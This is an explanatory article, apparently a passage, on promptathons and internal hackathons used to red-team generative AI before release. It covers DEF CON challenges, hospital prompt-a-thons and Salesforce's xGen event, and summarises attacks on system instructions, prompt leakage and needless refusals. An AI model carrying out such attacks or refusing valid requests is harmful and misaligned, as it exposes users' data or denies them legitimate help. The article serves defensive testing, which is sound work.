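# Promptathons and internal hackathons for finding AI risks before release

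## What promptathons and internal hackathons are

A promptathon (also spelled prompt-a-thon) is a time-limited event at which people, usually in teams, write and refine prompts for a generative AI system, which produces text, images or code from instructions in everyday language. Organisers may set the tasks or let participants choose them. An internal attack hackathon is a time-limited event at which people who work for an organisation try to make its own AI system fail or cause harm. Either kind of event can reveal faults in a product before its public release.

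Organisations gather people in this way because nobody can predict a generative model's failures from a specification, the document that states what software should do with each input. A tester of payroll software can work through that document line by line, but chatbot users can type anything, and small differences in wording change the result. *AI Red Teaming*, Salesforce's account of its own methods, gives the example of a user who means to ask about "Acme Inc.", types "Acme Kinc" and gets an unexpected answer. Most products also choose each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely, so the same prompt can produce a sound answer once and an invented one the next time. A prompt that fails one time in fifty looks fine to nearly everyone who tries it once. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) says that testing by attack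 became popular because such risks are difficult to work out analytically.

Many of these failures happen without an attacker. Salesforce separates malicious use from benign misuse, in which a well-meaning user gets a harmful or wrong result. For example, a marketer might ask for a list of customers likely to buy sneakers, and the model might sort them by presumed age or gender when their shopping history would have been enough. *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024), a study of software teams designing AI features, found the same problem in four sessions, where the model's answers reinforced stereotypes because of how the team had built its prompt. Benign misuse is hard to test for because a tester who is trying to cause trouble isn't behaving like an ordinary user. A responsible-AI practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) said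 that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

### Neighbouring methods

Red teaming means probing a system for harmful or unwanted behaviour so that its makers can correct it. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, found that most exercises on generative AI follow four steps: organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test later models. An internal attack hackathon fits this description, but a promptathon does so only if someone has asked the participants to look for harmful or unwanted behaviour.

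Some companies keep a permanent red team of specialists. Microsoft set one up for AI in 2018 and had it look for offensive and false content as well as security holes. Such teams held group sessions before anyone spoke of AI hackathons. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress test* (2022) quotes a practitioner describing live sessions in which colleagues try to break a product together. When one of them gets a worrying result, they tell the others and ask them to try it another way. A hackathon uses the same method but opens it to people who do not test AI for a living.

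A bug bounty rewards people for reporting faults, which they usually look for alone and in their own time. In internal use, also known as dogfooding, employees use a product for their everyday work before outsiders get it, and report faults that happen to get in their way. A fixed benchmark is a stored set of questions with a scoring rule. It allows a fair comparison between two versions of a model, but covers only the failures its makers had already thought of.

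| Method | Who takes part | How long | Aim | What the organisers record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptathon | Employees or students, mostly in mixed teams | An hour to a day, sometimes with weeks of preparation | Usually skills and ideas; sometimes risks | The best prompts, or prompts and faulty outputs |
| Internal attack hackathon | Employees, mostly not specialists | Hours to a few weeks | Make the system fail | Prompts, outputs and the harm claimed |
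| Permanent red team | Paid specialists | Project after project | Find and explain weaknesses | Issues for other teams to measure and fix |
| Bug bounty | Anyone eligible, working alone | A set period or indefinitely | Earn a reward for a valid fault | Individual fault reports |
| Internal use | Employees at their normal work | Weeks or months | Get work done | Complaints and usage logs |
| Fixed benchmark | No testers once someone has written it | As often as wanted | Measure and compare | Scores |

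Practitioners define these terms differently and run the events in different formats, so it is hard to tell from an event's label what happened there. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, and that some researchers suspect part of it is done for show. One cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in security see tests of fairness and ethics as "not really red-teaming". Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 pieces of red-teaming work, only 38 of which relied on people rather than automated attackers. The engagements they found lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some brought everyone into one room, while others were split into small tasks that people did whenever they liked.

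### Where the format came from

Hackathons began as events where people spent a day or two building working software together. Software firms also held "bug bashes", in which developers, testers and other staff set aside their normal work for a few hours to look for faults in one product. From 2000, the testers Jonathan and James Bach added structure to this kind of loose searching and called it session-based testing. Each session has a time limit and a charter, a short statement of what the tester is looking for, but the tester is otherwise free to improvise.

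Research on ordinary software testing gives some support for bringing in fresh people. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) reports on focus groups at four companies, including Ericsson and Sony Mobile. Practitioners said that people with a new perspective often find new defects and that scripted tests can bias the search, but they also stressed that a tester's skill matters a great deal. These are opinions, and nobody counted defects, but the same tension between fresh perspective and skill appears in the AI events.

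The use of outsiders to find problems has a separate origin. Singh and colleagues describe how web companies in the mid-2000s shortened their release cycles, tested less before launch and relied on users to report problems. By the early 2010s Google, Facebook and others were paying hackers for reports, while most companies were still more likely to threaten them. Model developers adopted parts of this practice in 2022, when OpenAI had outside experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2 and Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its language models.

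The group format became widely known through an event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran it with support from the White House, and eight developers supplied models. Alan Mislove, then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described it as the first public assessment of its kind and said that the organisers would give the data to the developers so that they could improve their models. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of first results, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days.

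Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit-card number, give a wrong sum, cite a non-existent US law, or claim to be a licensed therapist. They submitted only the conversations in which they believed they had succeeded, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, which is 42.3%, although the slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%. Because participants left out attempts they thought had failed, neither figure is an attack success rate, the share of all attempts that succeeded. Accepted submissions made up about 15% of all conversations.

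Letting participants choose their challenges also made coverage very uneven. The credit-card challenge drew 2,350 conversations. The challenge on overcorrection, in which a model treats similar questions differently because of excessive caution about a minority group, drew 191. A company most concerned about overcorrection would have received about a twelfth as much relevant testing as one most concerned about leaked secrets.

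Developers wanted many and varied testers because, CyberScoop reported, they were struggling to test at scale and recruit a diverse group for their own red teaming. Cristian Canton, who led engineering for responsible AI at Meta, hoped for failures that would surprise the company, according to Michigan Public (2023). OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' final report, which describes how innocent users can accidentally steer a model towards the answer they want to hear. They talk to it conversationally and volunteer their preferences and personal details, much as a manipulative attacker would. The report is less useful for comparing companies, because the dataset did not label conversations by vendor, and some vendors entered research models with little safety training while others entered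 complete systems with extra safety layers around the model.

All of this evidence comes from volunteers outside the companies, so it is about the format and only indirectly about what employees would find. The following year's event was more like a bug bounty. Participants attacked a single model, the openly published OLMo, and a panel from the model's safety programme judged their reports. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the panel paid cash to those who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the second event less flashy and more procedural than the first.

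### What "promptathon" usually means

Most events called promptathons have nothing to do with finding AI risks. Michael Schrage, a research fellow at MIT Sloan's Initiative on the Digital Economy, has led more than 100 of them since 2023 in companies, executive courses and MBA classes. *MIT researcher shares key lessons from over 100 AI prompt-a-thons* (Estrada, 2025) describes sprints of 60 to 90 minutes in which small teams from different departments design, test and revise prompts. The teams aim to improve performance figures, clarify how work gets done and challenge assumptions. Schrage encourages finance departments to forecast failures "until something breaks", but the purpose is to challenge beliefs about the business. Participants use the AI system for these exercises and do not examine the system itself.

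IT Brew's advice to organisers, *How to throw an effective promptathon* (April 2026), likewise presents the event as a hackathon for prompts and a way to get employees using AI tools. The security company Netskope held a one-day, company-wide promptathon competition in October 2025. IT Brew's *How do you boost AI use* (2026) reports that planning took two months and participants had two weeks to build their entries. It adds that one reason for the event was that many employees did not know they had access to Google's Gemini. Netskope (2025) says the aim was to spark creativity and build practical solutions to business problems. Hospitals, including NYU Langone Health, have also held promptathons.

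In a guide to "prompt challenges", a similar kind of event, OpenAI recommends them for people who are curious about AI but need a practical reason to try it. OpenAI lists unreliable output among the conditions that make a challenge less useful, but unreliable output is the reason to hold an event meant to find risks.

Promptathons can also be used to find risks, but this requires a different design from the usual training event. In training, teams drop a prompt that gives a bad answer and try a better one. At the end, the organisers keep the good prompts, as IT Brew's experts advise, and the record of what went wrong is lost. Judges reward usefulness, and Netskope chose department heads for its panel so that they would feel some ownership. HR Brew's *Citi’s HR leaders hosted a hackathon to jumpstart AI adoption* describes an internal event at which the bank asked staff to ignore their risk-averse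 instincts, which is sensible if the goal is new ideas. An event meant to find risks has to save the failed prompts with their outputs, and it needs judges who know the subject well enough to notice a fluent answer that is wrong.

An executive at the security company ArmorCode told IT Brew that organisers of training events should give participants a list of approved tools and datasets, because people will otherwise want to run their prompts on real data. The same advice applies to risk-finding events, where using real data could leak customer records and cause the sort of incident the event was meant to prevent.

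### Where the events come in testing before release

Salesforce describes a sequence that its testing may follow, though not as a fixed rule. Testing can start with a smoke test, a quick check that the product roughly works, so that developers can fix obvious faults before broader testing. Employees and subject experts may then test the product more broadly. Internal attack hackathons belong at this stage. In one, Salesforce reports, over 100 of its employees attacked a version of its xGen chat model. Testers may choose their own risks and write whatever they like, which Salesforce calls unstructured testing. In structured testing, they work through one category of harm at a time or play an assigned type of user.

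For automated testing, Salesforce takes attacks that people have already used successfully, generates randomised variations, sends these to the model and marks each one as passed or failed. A machine can run tens of thousands of these tests and repeat them after every change. Outside specialists may then attack the product, since they approach it differently from the people who built it. Salesforce recommends bug bounties after launch to catch harms that the earlier stages missed.

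A promptathon for risk fits best between the smoke test and the automated runs. If it comes earlier, participants will spend their hour rediscovering faults that the developers could have found in ten minutes. If it comes much later, there may be no time left to act on the results, and Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warns that finding vulnerabilities is of no use without a plan and the resources to deal with them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also points out that models and products keep changing once they are in use, so a risk found before launch may no longer be present in the updated system, or may have been underestimated. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reports that the organisers of the DEF CON events consider one-off exercises insufficient and think the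 field needs a shared system for tracking AI flaws, like the one for ordinary software.

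## How a promptathon is run and what it records

The most fully documented promptathon was a training event held on 18 August 2023 at NYU Langone Health, a large hospital group in New York. Small, Malhotra and colleagues (2024) explain in *The First Generative AI Prompt-A-Thon in Healthcare* that the hospital wanted its staff to use generative AI responsibly, partly because untrained employees might otherwise paste patient information into the public version of ChatGPT. Nobody was looking for faults in the system, but staff wrote nearly two thousand prompts while working on hospital documents, which is close to the raw material needed to search for benign misuse.

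### The NYU Langone event, step by step

Planning took four months. The organisers emailed the entire workforce and asked applicants about their jobs, their experience with generative AI and what they hoped to do with it. The committee chose 90 of the 412 applicants. It aimed for a mix of roles, seniority and experience, and looked for people who seemed determined to learn about the technology and use it, so probably few of them were sceptics. Seventy attended: 33 health professionals, 27 administrators and 10 researchers. Another 375 people watched the lectures online.

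Participants worked in GPT Studio, a web page the hospital had built for its private instance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A private instance is a copy of a model that runs under the organisation's own security controls. Hospital policy allowed staff to enter patient data into GPT Studio but not into a public chatbot. Users could switch between models, change how random the answers were and rewrite the system message, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's prompts.

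The documents were real clinical notes, patients' messages with the replies, grant applications and published articles. At least two reviewers went through each dataset by hand and replaced identifying details with placeholders. The organisers also kept every source below 4,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), or about 3,000 English words. Both precautions suited a training day, but they kept participants from seeing whether a model would reveal someone's name or lose track of a forty-page record. An event meant to find risks could replace the real names with invented ones and include a few full-length records.

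The morning consisted of 20-minute lectures and a warm-up game in which participants had the model invent a medical word. Speakers warned about hallucinations (invented content), omissions, wrong conclusions drawn from correct data, and sycophancy, in which a model gives a less accurate answer to match what the user seems to expect. Participants therefore started work knowing several ways the model could fail, although nobody asked them to record any failures.

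Participants met their teams over lunch. The organisers had planned twenty teams of four, whose members had similar interests but different jobs and levels of experience. Fifteen teams had clinical themes and five worked on research. Each team received project cards that set out a theme, its documents and a few core tasks, such as summarising a text or rewriting a discharge note in plain language for the patient. The teams then had two hours to work. Data scientists mentored up to two teams each, doctors and nurses with informatics training were available in every room, and technical staff watched a live display of usage and errors.

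Mentors judged the teams on how well they worked together, how much they improved, what their prompts produced and whether the hospital could put their best project into practice. The top award went to a team that used the model to write research aims from summaries of existing projects. Another winning team used it to check the methods in grant proposals for bias related to health equity. This was the closest any winner came to looking for faults, though the team was checking the proposals rather than the model.

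### What the event produced, and what it lost

Between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. participants submitted 1,944 prompts, 1,310 of them during the two-hour workshop. Users sent 24 prompts on average, but individual totals ranged from 1 to 74, so a few keen people can account for a large part of such a record. The hospital paid less than $300 for the models, or about 15 cents a prompt. The main demand was on staff time, with 56 staff supporting 70 participants on the day after months of planning.

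A fault in the storage format then made the text of 995 prompts, 51.2% of the total, unavailable for analysis. The live display would not have revealed the fault, because it tracked traffic and errors, and the system had blocked prompts on only four occasions. The loss was a nuisance for a training event, but a search for risks would have lost about half its evidence, and the missing prompts might not have been a random sample. If such a fault mainly affects prompts with tables or unusual characters, the surviving prompts will make the product look better at handling tables than it is. Organisers can guard against this with little effort by sending a few dozen awkward prompts through the system the week before the event and reading them back from storage.

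The organisers also ran a small experiment. They gave a random selection of the clinical teams sample prompts with their project cards and left the others to write their own from scratch. Survey answers did not differ between participants with and without samples. The mentors, however, saw some teams without samples suffer from "blank page anxiety" and struggle to begin, while teams with samples followed them closely at first and then refined them. The survey could have missed this difference because only 61 people answered it, and it asked how they felt at the end of the day, which a slow start may not have affected.

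The mentors' observation matters more for an event about risk, because if several teams start from the same sample and stay close to it, they will test the same small area several times. A sample for a task nobody will work on that day would show beginners what a prompt looks like without steering their search. Instructions also affect what people find, as a later section discusses.

### Trust without a count of failures

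In the survey, participants reported whether the event had increased their skill, efficiency, confidence, comfort and trust, and whether their own prompts had been creative and effective. The survey had no question about how often the model had been wrong, and the evaluation did not count failures. Of the 61 respondents, 55 believed that their prompts had been effective, but nobody checked whether the outputs were right.

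Asked whether the day had increased their tendency to trust the model's outputs, participants gave an average of 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, the lowest score of any item. One technologist wondered whether it was a trick question and added "Trust but verify!" The neutral point was 4, and 57% of respondents answered above it, so on balance participants reported that their trust had gone up. Small and colleagues nonetheless take the low score as evidence that they had encouraged healthy scepticism.

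The five respondents who said they "swear by" generative AI averaged 3.6, compared with 4.8 among people who had never used it and 4.9 among those who had tried it. Small and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have seen more errors. That is plausible, but in a group of five, changing one answer from 2 to 5 would raise the average by 0.6, so the result justifies little more than asking the question again at a larger event.

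Raising trust in a tool conflicts with finding its faults, because people check a tool less once they trust it. Training events also tend to discard bad answers in favour of better prompts.

Benign misuse causes harm when people trust a faulty output. If a nurse at a training event accepts a fluent summary that leaves out an allergy, the organisers can learn about a risk that a suspicious tester would not have shown them, but only if they keep the summary and someone else reads it. A training event can therefore supply useful evidence about risk, but organisers can't rely on the participants to notice the faults. A survey can show whether participants trust the model more, but not whether they have learned when to trust it. To check that, organisers could end the day with a short test in which participants sort correct outputs from subtly wrong ones.

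### Scoring the outputs

Promptathons differ in what they score. *First MLA AI Prompt-a-Thon Was a Winner!* (Ascher) describes one at a Medical Library Association conference in Milwaukee, where librarians submitted prompts and an AI system scored them almost immediately for clarity, logic and explicitness. Such scores help people write better prompts, but this method would not detect a false answer to a well-written prompt.

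Samsung Medical Center in Seoul hosted the Healthcare Prompt-a-thon on 17 November 2023, a competition that scored model outputs. It was open to outsiders, mostly researchers, students and doctors. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Framework of Large Language Models in Medical Documentation*, report that 52 people took part, alone or in pairs, and that the study evaluated 33 prompts. All the prompts ran on HyperCLOVA X, a Korean-language model made by NAVER. NAVER's cloud arm sponsored the event, and at least one author of the study was affiliated with a NAVER laboratory.

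A doctor, a surgeon, a nurse, an engineer and a linguist spent two months inventing the patient cases. In the main task, participants wrote a prompt to produce an emergency department record from a triage note, a transcript of the doctor's conversation with the patient and physical examination results. They received two example cases with ideal answers, got practice problems a week ahead and had about five hours on the day. The organisers then ran each submitted prompt once, on patient data the participants had not seen, so that nobody could win with a prompt that worked only on the examples.

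Four medical experts rated each record from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Accuracy scored lowest, at 2.61, and structure highest, at 3.30. The researchers also sorted every error into one of seven types and counted 212 errors, more than six per record. These errors came from prompts that participants had chosen to submit after hours of work, so an ordinary user's first attempt would probably have produced more. The models at both hospitals date from 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the counting method still applies.

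| Type of error | Count | Correlation with the experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Content that was not in the source | 75 | 0.11 |
| Wrong structure, with sections missing or added | 62 | −0.65 |
| Necessary content left out | 31 | 0.14 |
| Text of the prompt repeated in the record | 17 | −0.02 |
| Wrong detail, such as a number or a place | 15 | −0.18 |
| Content under the wrong heading | 11 | 0.11 |
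| Typing error | 1 | 0.07 |

The right-hand column contains the most useful result for anyone planning a search for risks. A correlation near −1 would mean that records with more errors of that type got much lower ratings, and a figure near zero means that the errors made no visible difference. Invented content was the most common fault, and it had no measurable effect on the experts' ratings. In one example, the model wrote that a patient did not smoke or drink, though the source mentioned neither. The experts were qualified and careful, but Seo and colleagues suggest that they let these entries pass because they had grown used to doctors' own notes, which often contain "None" where the truth is "Unknown". A company that had asked them only for an overall rating would have missed its product's most frequent fault.

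The experts gave lower ratings to records that lacked clinical reasoning. Errors in the possible diagnoses, the test plan and the treatment plan each had a correlation of −0.70 with the ratings. Each section also had exactly nine errors, which, together with the identical correlations, suggests that the same records lacked all three.

The study also shows how much the reliability of scores depends on the number of reviewers. Seo and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between scores reflect real differences between records and close to 0 when they mostly reflect disagreement between raters. For the average of four raters, it ranged from 0.65 for conciseness to 0.89 for clinical validity, with accuracy at 0.76. If R is the reliability of that average, the standard formula for the reliability of one rater is R / (4 − 3R), which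 gives about 0.44 for accuracy and 0.32 for conciseness. Many company events can spare only one reviewer for each output, so they should expect a good deal of noise in their scores.

The organisers ran each prompt only once, so nobody knows which of the 212 errors would recur if the prompts were run again. Seo and colleagues list this among the study's limits. It is a serious gap for developers because errors that occur every time need different fixes from occasional ones.

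### A promptathon planned to feed a product

Unlike the two hospital events, the Health Chatbot Prompt-a-thon, planned in Québec for 2026, was meant to help test a named product before its release. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration* (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the event as a source of material for CHAMP, a chatbot that will advise families about children's health. CHAMP is adapted from MARVIN, an earlier chatbot for people living with HIV.

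Under the plan, 60 to 80 patients, caregivers, clinicians, engineers and others would write prompts in two languages while MARVIN answered them live. Every team would include at least one patient or other partner from outside academia and at least one person with technical or clinical expertise. A jury would judge the answers for clarity, cultural safety, technical soundness, carbon footprint and whether a family could act on them. The organisers would record response times, readability scores, hallucination flags and the teams' discussions. Afterwards, the best prompts would go into the material that CHAMP draws on for its answers, and the developers would turn the jury's scoring criteria into automated tests. Promptathons rarely include that last step, which would have let the event affect later versions of the product.

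It is unclear whether the event took place. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of it and no announcement that it was cancelled. The Québec Digital Health Network (RSN), which was to host it within a scientific symposium, scheduled its Scientific Days for 30 and 31 March 2026 at Université Laval. RSN listed Leo Anthony Celi, who co-wrote the plan, among the speakers, but its event page did not mention a promptathon. *Coconstructing CHAMP, an Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Pediatric Infectious Symptoms Management*, the chatbot's research protocol, published in 2026 by Lin, Jaiswal and colleagues, sets out five phases of focus groups, workshops and observation, none of which is a promptathon. The event may have happened as a side project, or the workshops may have replaced it. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote that they had not yet shown that such events change design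 decisions, and that is still the case.

### Turning a training event into a search for risks

Most of what NYU Langone built would work for finding risks with few changes. The tasks need the fewest, because the project cards are based on real jobs and already lead participants to write prompts like those of real users. Some participants ignored their team's task and used the model on their own work. The mentors considered this a problem, but it would be useful to organisers looking for benign misuse, as long as the data are safe to use.

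A sensible event would use both real and invented documents. Real records contain the abbreviations, contradictions and gaps that lead models to make mistakes. Invented ones carry no privacy risk, and reviewers can spot omissions by comparing the output with a known right answer. The Korean cases were better organised than typical medical records, according to their makers, so a model might do worse on real records.

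A promptathon needs more careful logging than NYU Langone's had. Users there could change the model, the randomness and the system message, and the page used GPT-3.5 by default in the morning to cope with demand. If a prompt is stored without those settings, the answer may be impossible to reproduce. The mentors also noticed that the most successful participants conversed with the model instead of repeatedly rewriting their first prompt, so the cause of a bad answer may lie several messages back.

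| What to store | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation and any documents supplied | To see whether the source, the prompt or an earlier answer caused the fault |
| Model version, settings and system message | To run the same test again |
| Time and an anonymous code for the user | To tell ten people with one problem from one person who reported it ten times |
| What the user was trying to do | To separate benign misuse from a deliberate attack |
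| Any flag, with the user's reason | To decide what to read first |

The CHAMP protocol covers part of this list for its own workshops. Lin and colleagues plan to store prompts, answers, times and anonymous user codes, and to keep the key that links codes to people elsewhere. An automatic filter will remove personal details before the chatbot processes them. This protects participants, but the workshops can't test how the chatbot would handle such details if the filter failed.

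Participants also need a quick way to flag a bad output when they see it, because by the end of the afternoon they will have forgotten most of the odd answers they got. A button beside each answer and a one-line field for the reason would be enough. It also helps if judges score a documented failure as highly as a clever prompt.

Participants still can't flag faults they don't recognise, and the Korean results suggest that experts overlook familiar ones too. Reviewers therefore have to read some outputs that nobody flagged. They also need a written list of error types to look for when checking outputs against the source, because an overall impression of quality isn't enough. It helps to test the list beforehand, as the Korean organisers did with ten volunteers two weeks before their event.

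This review accounts for most of the cost. At three minutes per prompt, one expert would need more than 65 hours to read all 1,310 prompts from NYU Langone's two-hour workshop, and four experts each reading every prompt would need more than 260 hours in total. A company that budgets for the room, food and model but not for these hours will end up with conversations that nobody has read.

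## How an internal attack hackathon is run

The fullest public account of an internal attack hackathon appears to come from Salesforce, a business software company that invited its staff to attack a chat model from xGen, its own family of language models. Salesforce's ethics office, AI researchers and offensive security team organised the event. They had seen few exercises that tested AI for business use and wanted to prepare xGen for the work Salesforce's customers would give it.

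### Recruitment and briefing

The organisers advertised in internal channels for AI discussion, product testing and security. More than 100 employees took part over several weeks, some in person in Palo Alto, California, and others remotely around the world. Salesforce hoped to attract people with varied lives and perspectives, but anyone who reads those channels already has some interest in AI, testing or security, and employees who don't read them probably missed the invitation.

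Several weeks is long for a hackathon. The length let people in distant time zones join, and participants who got stuck could return to an idea the next day. But developers may update the model during a long event, and early and late results then concern different systems. Organisers can avoid this by keeping the same version until the end.

Salesforce gave participants a list of seven risk areas as inspiration and left them free to choose. The right-hand column below lists what a reviewer would need to confirm a successful attack in each area, and is not part of Salesforce's list.

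| Risk area | What participants could try to find out | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Business use | Whether the model reveals sensitive customer data | Knowledge of what data the model could reach |
| General use | Whether it states falsehoods | A reliable source |
| Brand | Whether it disparages Salesforce or another public company | A rule that separates criticism from disparagement |
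| Behaviour | Whether it contradicts itself | The whole conversation |
| Languages | Whether it does in another language what it refuses in English | Someone who reads both |
| Security | Whether known attacks on its instructions work | The system message |
| Code | Whether it writes inefficient code | A programmer |

Letting participants choose what to test suits a search for unexpected faults, and Salesforce said it wanted to find novel ones. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will test a particular area. Salesforce notes that structured testing can supply enough examples of one kind of harm to train a model to avoid it.

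### The interface and the log

In earlier exercises, Salesforce collected results in a spreadsheet, but participants disliked copying prompts into it. For the hackathon, the organisers built a chat page that required no programming and automatically stored every prompt and response, along with a session number and the participant's feedback. Automatic storage also makes the record more complete, because people who copy their work by hand tend to leave out failed attempts and the opening turns of long conversations.

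Salesforce let participants write in any style or language, restart the conversation, or rewrite the system message, hoping this would lead to more creative attacks. Rewriting the system message makes the results harder to interpret, because a developer who builds on xGen may be able to change that message, but an ordinary user of a finished chatbot can't. A fault that appears only after such a change matters a good deal for a model offered to developers and much less for a locked product, so reviewers have to separate these faults from those that appear without it.

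### Anonymity

Employees could also take part anonymously, and Salesforce reports that most of the unconventional attacks came from anonymous participants. The obvious explanation is embarrassment, since testing a model for offensive output may mean typing things an employee would not want a manager to read next to their name.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a Bloomberg paper, offers some support for this. It draws on four red-teaming events for systems that answer financial questions. The participants, who may not all have been employees, had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance. They were noticeably reluctant to test for discrimination and offensive language. Annotators labelled only 10 of the 10,400 inputs as discriminatory and 46 as offensive. The organisers had not asked for these categories either, so reluctance explains only part of the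 low counts.

Salesforce's observation doesn't show that anonymity made people more inventive. Employees who already had an outlandish idea may have chosen the anonymous option before trying it, and some of them would have tried it under their own names. Salesforce doesn't say how many participants were anonymous or how it decided which attacks were unconventional.

Anonymity also prevents anyone from asking participants what they were trying to do, or checking on them if the output was disturbing. Giving participants anonymous codes and storing the key that links codes to names separately, as planned for the CHAMP workshops, would solve both problems if someone outside the participants' own management kept the key. Some people will hold back if they know a key exists, so an organiser who mainly wants unusual attacks might still prefer full anonymity.

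### Scores, prizes and self-reported success

Participants decided for themselves whether an attack had worked and could mark it as a success at any point in the conversation. A live leaderboard showed who had the most successes. Salesforce gave prizes for the largest number of successful attacks and for the most interesting ones.

A prize for the largest number of successful attacks encourages repetition, because once participants find a weak spot, they can raise their score fastest by changing a few details and using it again. The prize also draws people towards easy targets, since making a chatbot contradict itself earns as many points as making it leak a customer's records. The repeats have some value because developers can use many variations of one attack to train a filter, but they make it unclear whether a total of 500 successes might represent 500 faults or five.

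Rewarding the most interesting attack encourages people to move on from a weak spot once they have found it. But judges have to read the entries and agree on what is interesting, and an ingenious attack may expose only a trivial harm. All four people who won for quantity worked in AI research or security, while the three who won for interest were an AI researcher, a policy manager and a communications lead. Seven winners are too few to establish a pattern, but the prize for interest also gave people without technical jobs a realistic chance of winning.

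CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that the organisers of the 2024 public contest were looking for larger flaws rather than one-off successes, and gave a grand prize for the best single submission. A company could do the same, or it could give points only for the first report of each fault, with more points for serious ones. Either way, someone has to check entries during the event. Salesforce avoided this by letting participants score themselves.

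Self-scoring is fast but unreliable. Participants competing for a prize have a reason to count doubtful cases. At DEF CON in 2023, graders accepted only about 42% of the conversations that participants submitted as successes. If Salesforce's staff were equally optimistic, a grader would have accepted eight or nine of every 20 successes on the leaderboard. Participants also miss real failures, as the medical experts in Seoul did when they overlooked invented entries in patient records.

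A written definition of success reduces both errors. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. They write about computer security, where the same code can defend or attack a network, but several of Salesforce's areas need a definition just as much. For example, two participants could easily disagree about whether a lukewarm remark about a competitor is disparaging.

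After the event, Salesforce invited all participants to sessions to explain their strategies. Some had attacked software for a living, while others had never tried to attack an AI model and said they had learned from the experience. Holding these sessions at the end was sensible because participants who hear about a successful method early are likely to copy it.

### Analysing the conversations

Salesforce reviewed the thousands of prompts and responses from the hackathon using human readers, simple automatic rules and language models acting as judges. Reviewers sorted them by type of harm, such as privacy, bias or toxicity, and calculated how often attacks succeeded and how often the model refused in each category. Developers could use the success rates to decide which category to work on first. The company doesn't explain whether the success and refusal rates were based on participants'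 own verdicts or the reviewers'.

The analysts also looked for features that successful attacks shared, such as length, language, number of turns and the presence of code. Such comparisons can mislead because participants chose their own methods. If the most skilled people preferred long conversations, long conversations will appear more dangerous than they would be if beginners used them. Someone would have to run the same attack in short and long forms to separate the effect of length from that of skill.

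Salesforce found it worth checking for circular refusals, in which the model declines or gives a mild warning and then answers anyway. An automatic rule that searches for apologetic phrases would count such an answer as a refusal even though the user got what they asked for, which is a good reason to have a person or a second model read the whole response.

The reviewers also looked for valid requests that the model needlessly refused. This matters commercially because developers can make almost any model look safe by training it to refuse more. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and they score the user's request separately from the model's response. Reviewers can then identify benign misuse, where an innocent request gets a harmful answer. A single "attack succeeded" button would not record that distinction.

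Bloomberg's annotators labeled inputs and outputs separately. They judged more than half of the inputs unsafe (5,898 of 10,400), but only about a tenth of the outputs (772 of 7,340). There were fewer outputs because some inputs didn't produce one, for reasons that included technical failures and built-in guardrails.

Careful labelling takes a lot of work. At least three trained people labelled most items, with the majority deciding each label, and two experts labelled another 2,337. That comes to at least about 50,000 judgements, which would take over 400 hours at half a minute each.

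An attack hackathon is a poor way to measure needless refusals, because few participants behave like ordinary customers. Even the safe inputs from Bloomberg's events included trick questions and fragments of longer attacks. The researchers therefore had financial experts write another 649 questions that a client might ask on a normal working day.

Both sets of questions proved useful for testing guardrails. Salesforce ran its participants' prompts, without the responses, through the filters in its Trust Layer, the protective software around its models, to see which ones the filters would flag, but it didn't publish the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI* reports a similar test of four publicly available guardrail models. With their default settings, the guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and wrongly flagged no more than 0.5% of the ordinary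 questions. When the researchers added descriptions of financial risks to the guardrails' instructions, the best of them caught 35% but flagged 32.8% of the ordinary questions. A company that tested only unsafe inputs would have seen the improvement but missed the increase in wrongly blocked questions. The guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Salesforce passed its data to several teams. Developers used it in safety training for more than one xGen model and to improve a filter that detects attempts to override a system's instructions. It also led to research on prompt leakage, in which a model reveals instructions meant to stay hidden. The organisers' main advice to others is to have the analysis software ready before the event, because model training moves quickly and results that take months to sort may describe a version developers have already replaced.

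The company's account doesn't include success rates, either overall or by category, the number of confirmed failures, or a comparison of the model before and after the extra training. Other organisations can copy the hackathon's design, but they can't tell from the account how much it found or whether xGen became safer as a result.

### Other company and government events

*Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* (Groll, 2023) quotes Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, as saying that "one thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale". Salesforce's turnout, however, shows that a big employer can gather a fair number of participants. Most other published accounts describe events that included outsiders or had a narrower purpose.

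| Event | Participants | Time | Target | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, xGen | Over 100 employees | Several weeks | One chat model | Thousands of prompts and responses |
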